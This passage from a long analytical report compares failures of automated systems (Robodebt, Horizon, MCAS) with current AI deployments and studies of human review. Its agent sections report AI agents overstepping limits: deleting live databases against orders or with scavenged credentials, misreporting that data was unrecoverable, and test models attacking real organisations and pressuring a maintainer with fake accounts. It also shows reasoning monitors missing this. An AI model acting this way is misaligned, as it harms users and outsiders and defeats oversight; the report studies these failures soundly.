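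Compensation has been slow. By the middle of 2025 the schemes had paid more than £1 billion, but the inquiry still asked ministers to explain what "full and fair financial redress" meant, as the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) records. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee called on ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the main schemes by the end of the year, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Britain's benefits department had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's help, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of those cases was still dragging on.

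### MCAS and control authority

Engineers use the word "authority" in a physical sense. A system's control authority is how far and how forcefully it can move a machine's controls. An autopilot that can turn the rudder by only two degrees has less authority than one that can turn it by ten. This is closer to "access" in the welfare example.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

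In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and it acted only when it detected both a high angle to the airflow and an unusually strong force on the aircraft. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. Air flowing slowly over the tail pushes on it less, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's full travel in the nose-down direction. They also dropped the force requirement, because slow flight does not produce such strong forces. The safety analysis Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, still used the 0.6-degree figure.

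Raising the limit per activation to 2.5 degrees made MCAS about four times as powerful, but its total authority was greater still because it could activate repeatedly. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser with the switches on their controls, MCAS waited five seconds and then moved it again if the sensor still reported a high angle. Unless the pilots fully reversed each movement, the movements could add up until the stabiliser reached its limit.

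### One sensor

The Boeing 737 Max had two sensors measuring the angle of the airflow, one on each side of the nose, but its flight-control software, MCAS, used only one at a time. In both crashes the sensor in use failed, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* explains.

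Comparing the two sensors would have made this much less likely. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on one sensor will receive a false signal that often. If the system acts only when both sensors agree, and they fail independently, the rate falls to one flight in 10 billion. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the same maintenance mistake could damage both sensors. When two sensors disagree, comparing them also doesn't reveal which one is right. But MCAS could have switched itself off whenever they disagreed, because pilots could fly the aircraft safely without it.

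Boeing relied on the pilots to stop MCAS if it went wrong. They could do this with two switches between their seats, and US guidelines assumed that they would react to such a fault within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem, long enough for MCAS to complete its full movement. The pilot rated the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, six internal Boeing reports over several years mentioned the test, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to.

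During development, one Boeing employee asked about repeated MCAS activations and another about the system's reliance on a single sensor, but the company did not investigate thoroughly. Boeing also concealed MCAS from the pilots who would have to stop it, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported from a congressional inquiry. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) adds that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, though not every such decision concerned MCAS.

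Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing everyone on board. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same software and the same faulty sensor. They used the two switches to cut power to the stabiliser, flew the rest of the way by hand and landed safely. The outcome depended on whether the crew's check on the software worked.

After the crash Boeing told airlines how to respond, and an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. Its pilots knew about MCAS and cut the power to the stabiliser, but by then MCAS had moved it so far, and the aircraft was flying so fast, that they could not move it back by hand. They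 then turned the power on again.

The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second, four and a half months after the first and more than six years after the simulator test. In a 2021 deal with US prosecutors, Boeing agreed to put $500 million into a fund for the victims' families. A second deal added about $445 million, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal charge against the company.

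### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Horizon | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Annual income spread evenly over fortnights | Discrepancies and silence treated as fraud | Bugs in branch accounts | One faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly |
| What the output could do | Create a debt and start collecting it | Impose repayment and a large penalty | Serve as proof of a debt or theft | Push the aircraft's nose down |
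| Main failure of checks | Officers removed; tribunal rulings ignored | No human review of many cases | Courts presumed the computer was right | Pilots not told; internal test not disclosed |
| People harmed | About 433,000 | About 40,000 | About 1,000 prosecuted; thousands more paid false shortfalls | 346 killed |
| First warning to halt | 5 years | Under 2 years from launch | About 15 years, to the end of prosecutions | Over 6 years from the simulator test; 4½ months from the first crash |
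| Redress by 2026 | Refunds of about A$750m; settlements of A$112m and A$548.5m | Refunds of $20.8m; settlement of $20m | More than £1bn, with claims still open | About $945m for families through deals with prosecutors, besides private settlements |

The seriousness of the harm depended on whether it could be reversed as well as on how many people it reached. Robodebt affected more than a thousand times as many people as MCAS killed, but most of the people Robodebt affected eventually got their money back. Institutions also responded faster to the MCAS crashes because crashes are obvious, and regulators acted within days of the second one. A false debt looks like a real one until somebody checks it, so a welfare agency can keep issuing false debts for years and even count them as savings.

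These cases show that a system does not need to be highly capable to cause grave harm. They do not show that such a system could cause a catastrophe on the scale of China's famine, let alone human extinction. In all four cases, courts, journalists and regulators outside the institution could still act, and they eventually stopped the harm.

### Was the software really to blame?

Some people deny that these events were failures of technology. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that "Lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. Robodebt fits this view even better, because the program divided the numbers correctly and officials had chosen the formula to save money. On this view, the software was only a tool for carrying out a bad policy, and enough clerks with calculators could have done the same.

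It took years to establish how much officials knew about Robodebt's legal problems. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe in a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Two years later the Royal Commission, which had nearly a million documents, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. People at the Post Office and Boeing also knew of serious problems. The evidence that people knew early on is weakest for MiDAS, where the fault may have been mostly carelessness.

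However, the department would have found it very hard to assemble the army of clerks. Robodebt's first plan was to examine 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. The department could have hired more officers, but they would have cost much of the money the scheme was supposed to save, and some would probably have noticed that the debts made no sense. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Officials supplied the bad rule, and software let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without paying anyone to look at each case.

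The distinction also matters less for MCAS and Horizon, where the software malfunctioned or responded to false data. No executive wanted MCAS to crash an aircraft. Executives' dishonesty explains why the faults lasted so long, but not why they existed. Anyone deciding how much authority to give a program would be unwise to assume that the people in charge will admit its mistakes, since in three of these four cases they did not.

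### Would better software have helped?

The cases give less support to the strong claim that authority and checks matter more than capability. If Horizon had kept accurate accounts instead of producing false shortfalls, the Post Office would not have harmed anyone by trusting its figures. A version of MCAS that detected a broken sensor would have prevented both crashes. In these two cases, making the software more reliable would have worked as well as giving it less authority.

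Robodebt is different because the necessary information was missing. A person can earn $20,800 in a year in many ways, so no system, however intelligent, could work out from the annual total alone which fortnights had no income. A modern AI agent could do better only by gathering more evidence, for instance by reading payslips or writing to employers, as the department's officers used to do. A capable agent might also have pointed out that the scheme was unlawful, but the government did not listen when the department's lawyers and the tribunal said so.

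The comparisons within each case are stronger evidence that checks matter. Tax office data was a useful starting point when officers investigated it, but the same kind of data led to false debts when nobody did. MiDAS made far fewer mistakes when staff were involved, and a crew that knew which switches to use survived the same fault that destroyed the aircraft the next day. None of these is a clean experiment. Officers had chosen the most suspicious files, for example, and the crew that survived had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help. But all three comparisons favor checks, and the things they compare are much more alike than those in a study of medieval kings can be.

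### The systems that no inquiry studied

Governments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so a payroll program that has paid everyone correctly for twenty years does not get one. Famous disasters therefore cannot show how often automated decisions cause disaster, and they can also mislead about the causes.

All four of these systems had weak checks. How strongly this suggests that weak checks cause disasters depends on how common they are among all automated systems, which nobody has counted. If 90% have weak checks, four systems chosen at random would all have them 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the pattern would mean very little. If only 20% do, the chance is 0.16% (0.2⁴), and the pattern would be striking. Investigators also tend to find weak checks after a disaster, because any check that failed to prevent it looks weak in hindsight.

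Some software given real authority has a good record. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is about to happen, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness in a tight turn, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force and the manufacturer credit it with saving more than ten pilots.

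For those few seconds the software has as much authority as MCAS had. But it waits until the last moment at which it can still prevent a crash, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and it gives control back afterward. A false alarm normally causes a brief, unwanted climb, which the pilot can override. In the formula for the welfare program, the harm from each error is small and a check is available immediately. The pilot controls that check and has every reason to use it well, because the pilot's life depends on it. Only the department could switch off Robodebt, although its victims had the strongest reason to stop its errors.

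Other versions of MCAS provide a second comparison. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* contrasts the version on the 737 MAX with an earlier one that Boeing built for a military tanker, which compared two sensors and gave priority to the pilot's own movements of the controls. The tanker has not had an MCAS crash, but there are too few of these aircraft for this to prove much. The redesigned 737 MAX is better evidence. Before the aircraft could return to service in late 2020, the FAA required MCAS to use both sensors and to stay off if they disagreed. It can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls.

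The 737 MAX has flown many more flights since the grounding than before it, and investigators did not blame MCAS for any crash in the aircraft's first four years back in service. Pilots also received new training, so this record can't be attributed to the redesign alone. The redesigned MCAS is less powerful, and it is also more reliable because it can detect a faulty sensor. But Boeing did not have to make the software much more sophisticated, and it still does the same job with the two sensors the aircraft already had.

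## What authority do AI systems hold now, and how reliable are they?

In late 2026, governments and large companies mostly describe their AI systems as advisers, whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. Some systems have more authority: they make default decisions, which take effect unless someone steps in, or final decisions, which take effect at once. Official descriptions are a poor guide to how much authority a system has. They sometimes understate it, and in one famous case they greatly overstated it.

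### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess each bid for public contracts independently. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported Rama's promise that Diella would oversee all public contracts and be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Taken literally, these plans would have given software close to final authority over a large part of a state's spending.

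The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so formal authority stayed with a person. Diella doesn't seem to have practical authority yet. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page that cites figures for 2025, includes a speech in which Rama said that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. On the same page, the government promises that people will still make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, described only an aim to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. Neither politician mentioned a contract that Diella had awarded.

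The planned role could still carry real authority. Rama wants Diella to use more than 40 public registers to assemble a file on every business. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Whoever writes a specification can make it so narrow that only one company qualifies, and the official who signs the contract may have little left to decide.

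A year after the announcement, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. An evaluator that cannot take bribes would not have helped him, and appeals can check procurement only if losing bidders dare to make them.

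By Rama's figures, Albania cut contracts negotiated without competition from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% before it had an AI system for awarding contracts.

### Cancelling contracts and grants

Language models have probably had more influence over public spending in the United States, where they hold no official title. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, used one to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, and it flagged more than 2,000. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and that the model sometimes valued a contract worth about $35,000 at $34 million.

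The program's recommendations were officially only advice. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and the engineer who wrote the program said nobody should simply do what it recommended. But ProPublica also reported that staff sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a contract. If a contract was cancelled unless someone defended it in that time, the program's recommendation was the default decision.

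DOGE staff also gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to evidence in a lawsuit. The agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. The main problem was the aim that officials set, as it was with Robodebt, and a more accurate model would not have solved it. Almost any museum or history project relates to diversity in some way, so a correct answer could still be a bad reason to cancel a grant.

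### Approving medical treatment

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Many let software approve requests but say that a clinician makes every denial. California has required a clinician for denials based on medical necessity since 2025. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, adopted a similar arrangement in January 2026 for a six-state trial in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain procedures.

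This division of authority is sensible because a wrong approval costs money, while a wrong denial can leave someone without care. The incentives in the Medicare trial are less reassuring, because the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. They therefore gain if their software flags more requests as doubtful and their clinicians agree.

Outsiders can seldom tell how often such systems are wrong. In a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients' families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict cut off payment for nursing care too early, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that those who do win more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage. On the families' figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with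 strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far below 90%, but it could still be high enough to harm thousands of people.

### Choosing military targets

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found about 10% of the identifications wrong. If that rate held throughout, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said that they often spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike.

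The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. These accounts differ on how much authority the software really had, but in all of them a human formally approved each strike. That approval is weak evidence of human control if it took 20 seconds.

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase does not specify how long a commander must spend on a target or what evidence the commander must see. The dispute over Claude showed that the US defence department had built a commercial language model into several of its systems. Armed forces don't publish error rates for the software that helps them choose targets. They may struggle to calculate these rates themselves, because it is often hard to establish who was killed.

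### Agents that can delete things

AI systems now make many final decisions about files, programs and servers. An agent with write access to a database can delete the data before anyone has a chance to object.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The agent was able to delete the database because it had permission to write to it during development. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones to remove that access.

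PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a password problem during a routine task. The agent then searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database in about nine seconds. The company had created that credential to manage web addresses, but the hosting service's credentials also allowed users to delete stored data. The deletion also erased the most recent backups, which were on the same volume as the database, though the hosting company later recovered the data.

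The third case came from a test by Anthropic staff. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the model found a real company with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. It attacked the same company in four runs. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise because it was reachable. When researchers replayed the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

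Each of these agents had more access than its owner meant to give it. A fairly weak agent could have deleted the same databases, although the second agent needed some skill to find a credential, as did the third to break into a company. Human employees also delete live databases by mistake, and nobody has shown that agents do it more often for the same amount of work.

Very few organisations have counted how often such incidents happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work for signs that a model had reached the real internet. It reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found four incidents, involving seven runs, in which a model broke into outsiders' systems. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those runs had no internet connection and so could not have done this.

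### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The incidents show what can go wrong, but not how well agents usually perform. One of the most realistic measures of that is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on freelance projects such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The 230 used for scoring are kept private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

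The agent receives the client's brief and any files it needs. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of the 230 projects |
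|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 37 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 95 |

The middle figure comes from The Decoder and the latest from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). After a sixteenfold improvement in thirteen months, any judgement about what agents can be trusted with may soon be out of date.

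Fable 5.2's 58.7% failure rate overstates how often it makes a harmful error, because most clients would notice an unfinished animation or an ugly floor plan and refuse to pay for it. They would lose some time, but they would not use the bad work. The harm depends on the failures that nobody catches, as with the welfare program.

An agent that fails less often can still leave clients with more hidden faults if its failures are harder to spot. Suppose an agent fails on 58.7% of projects and the client misses one failure in twenty. About 2.9% of projects then go ahead with a serious fault. If a better agent fails on only 10% of projects, but its failures look so professional that the client misses half of them, 5% of projects go ahead with a serious fault. Nobody has measured how many of the failures on the index clients would miss, so we don't know whether newer agents are leaving clients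 with fewer hidden faults or more.

The automation rate can also overstate how well an agent performs. Evaluators have a fixed time to check the files it submits for each project, so they may miss subtle errors. The score also excludes any damage the agent does elsewhere while it works, so an agent that deleted the client's archive would still get full marks for an excellent report.

The projects also leave out much of what makes exercising authority difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires dealing with other people, and had the professional who did each job supply everything needed to complete it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that a high score would not show that AI can automate a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index does not test whether an agent would notice that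 a benefit claimant's medical record is missing, or whether it would stop and ask.

### The UK test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has documented in detail an agent going far beyond what anyone had authorised. In July 2026 it set seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on so that the models could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse for hacking, as it does to measure the most a model can do. The public does not get these models without those safeguards.

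AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, including 10 in which an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, when nobody was watching the agents work. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour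 of the alert.

The test was partly to blame. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended and behaved the same way.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a fictional character in the exercise, so it might have made a mistake. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code and edited its notes on its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let it continue on a simulated internet, where it could not hurt anyone, and separately asked it what an attack would do.

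As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour did not change. With 16 pieces of evidence in its notes, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

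Most of the other models in the study also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in these replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. For the older models, recognising a simulation could have had the opposite effect, since a model has less reason to hold back when no one real can be hurt. The replays are therefore better evidence of a gap between what the models say and what they do than of how often they would attack real people.

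The gap between what a model says it would do and what it does matters to any institution choosing an AI system. A benefits agency might ask a model whether it would ever cut off a claimant without evidence, get an excellent answer, and still learn little about what the model will do on the four-hundredth step of a difficult task. AISI (2026) also connects this gap to ordinary use, where people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

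Reading the model's reasoning is not a dependable safeguard either. In a separate test incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later found that its monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed this, because the model repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated, which led the monitors to the same conclusion. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models are better, but their failure rate is still too high to trust them with sensitive access.

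Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models in the world that summer, but it was still mediocre for a role that gave it an open internet connection with nobody watching.

### Do authority and reliability match?

| Use | Authority on paper | Authority in practice | Public evidence of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian procurement | A ministry | No known role in awarding contracts | None yet |
| US contract and grant reviews | Advice | Default decisions where staff had little time to object | Individual mistakes, but no overall rate |
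| Health insurance | Automatic approval; clinicians deny | Depends on how carefully clinicians review | Appeals, which few patients make |
| Military targeting | Advice | Disputed | Officers' account of one sample |
| Software agents | Whatever the user permits | Final, within the agent's access | Incidents, but no count of ordinary use |

AI systems' authority matches their reliability well where someone inspects the work before it has any effect and bears the consequences if it is bad. A client who commissions a design from an agent can reject the design, so an agent that succeeds only 41% of the time may still be useful. Agents with broad credentials are a poor match, since their owners often discover the extent of the access only after an agent has used it.

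There is too little public evidence to say whether AI systems are reliable enough for decisions about grants, medical care and military targets. The evidence does not show that they are generally worse than the officials and clinicians who did this work before, whose error rates are often also unknown. The institutions involved are using these systems without having published the figures that would justify doing so.

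Some of those figures would be easy to produce. An insurer could pick 300 of its denials at random, whether or not anyone had appealed them, and have independent doctors review them without seeing the software's recommendation. If 30 turned out to be wrong, the insurer could estimate that 10% of its denials were wrong, give or take 3.4 percentage points. Armed forces would find this much harder, because they often cannot go back and examine the case.

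## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Institutions that use AI for serious decisions often point to a person who approves each one. That person has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. But someone or something else may have real authority, which is actual control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an influential economic model of how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. The model is about managers and employees, but much of it also fits a caseworker who signs off a program's recommendations.

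### How approval becomes a formality

In the model, a proposer investigates several possible projects and recommends one to an overseer, who can accept or overrule the recommendation. The overseer learns how good each project is with probability E, and the proposer with probability e. An overseer who has this knowledge picks the best project, whatever the proposer recommends. An overseer who lacks it approves the proposer's choice, because a blind guess would probably turn out worse. The proposer therefore has real authority with probability

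(1 − E) × e

Suppose the proposer knows the answer 90% of the time. The table compares an overseer who studies the cases closely with one who has little time to do so.

| | Overseer knows 80% of the time | Overseer knows 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides from own knowledge | 80% | 10% |
| Overseer approves an informed proposal | 18% | 81% |
| Neither knows the answer | 2% | 9% |

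Both overseers can refuse a proposal and both sign every decision, but the busy one leaves four fifths of the decisions to the proposer. This does no harm if the overseer and the proposer want the same things. If the proposer's favourite project is worth half as much to the overseer as the best one, the attentive overseer gets 89% of the greatest possible benefit (0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5) and the busy one gets about 51%, before counting the effort of checking.

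A good proposer also gives the overseer less reason to check. The overseer's gain from learning the answer is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the share of the best result that the overseer gets from the proposer's favourite project and e is the probability that the proposer knows the answer. If α is 0.9, this factor is 0.55 when the proposer knows the answer half the time, but only 0.145 when the proposer knows it 95% of the time. A sensible overseer will therefore check a more capable program less. Aghion and Tirole add that the proposer gains real authority when the overseer has too many decisions to make or has to make them urgently.

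The model is too optimistic about AI because it assumes that a proposer who doesn't know the answer will say so, and that nothing then happens. Language models often answer anyway, as they did with questions about Colombian law, and an overseer who doesn't know the answer either can't tell that it is a guess. In the cases in the bottom row of the table, the overseer would then be approving guesses. Out of 100,000 benefit files, the attentive overseer would approve 2,000 guesses and the busy one 9,000.

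One of the model's main arguments for leaving the proposer alone is that employees put less effort into finding good projects if they expect their boss to overrule them. That argument also fails for software, because a caseworker's rejections don't reduce a program's effort.

A reviewer who knows a lot about the recommended option may still have little control if the software decides which options to present. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that such a system can gain real authority even though managers keep the right to sign. Park also compared versions of an open-weight model before and after its developer trained it to follow certain values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified doing so. The manager who signs may therefore be approving a priority that the software's supplier chose.

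### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 young adults from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

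Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the young adults in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones where the advice was correct. They estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the young adults 18.2%. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

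The cadets were also better at judging when to listen. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, whereas the young adults hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Military training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task before the experiment began. They got 77% of the practice rounds right. The young adults got 52%, about what guessing would give, so they had a decent reason to take advice.

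Both groups also failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of all trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting a correct machine can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

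People also leave errors alone because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. An institution could therefore weaken its own check just by making reviewers fill in a form before they can disagree.

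Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of error, because their participants could revise an answer only after getting a recommendation. Such errors matter a good deal for a benefits agency whose caseworkers read only the files that a program has marked, because the caseworkers will never see a mistake in an unmarked file.

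Many of these experiments exaggerate the problem for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Most of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing a task unlike their real work. When experts did something close to their own job, the evidence was much weaker or absent. However, experiments also leave out some reasons people have to agree with a machine in a real job, such as a large backlog or a manager who dislikes delays.

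### Accepting the advice that fits a prejudice

Reviewers can also accept recommendations that match what they already believe and question those that do not. This is harder to notice than blanket approval, because a reviewer who rejects some recommendations looks independent.

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for both problems. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm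 or the expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm that discriminated against foreigners. The civil servants may therefore have been unusually alert to discrimination. So the experiments show that selective acceptance can happen, but not that officials are generally prone to it.

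These findings also don't show that people resist wrong advice. The Dutch comparison of an algorithm with a human expert tested whether people trust machines more than experts, and found that they didn't. Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human advisers. Reviewers who defer equally to both can still approve many errors.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Reviewers make some decisions better and others worse, so counting the errors they catch isn't enough. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human review.

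Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23. These figures are Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

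| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People advised by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Adding human judgement cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10% on the bird task but raised it from 27% to 31% on the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, human reviewers are least useful where the AI is already better than they are, which is also where institutions are most tempted to use AI.

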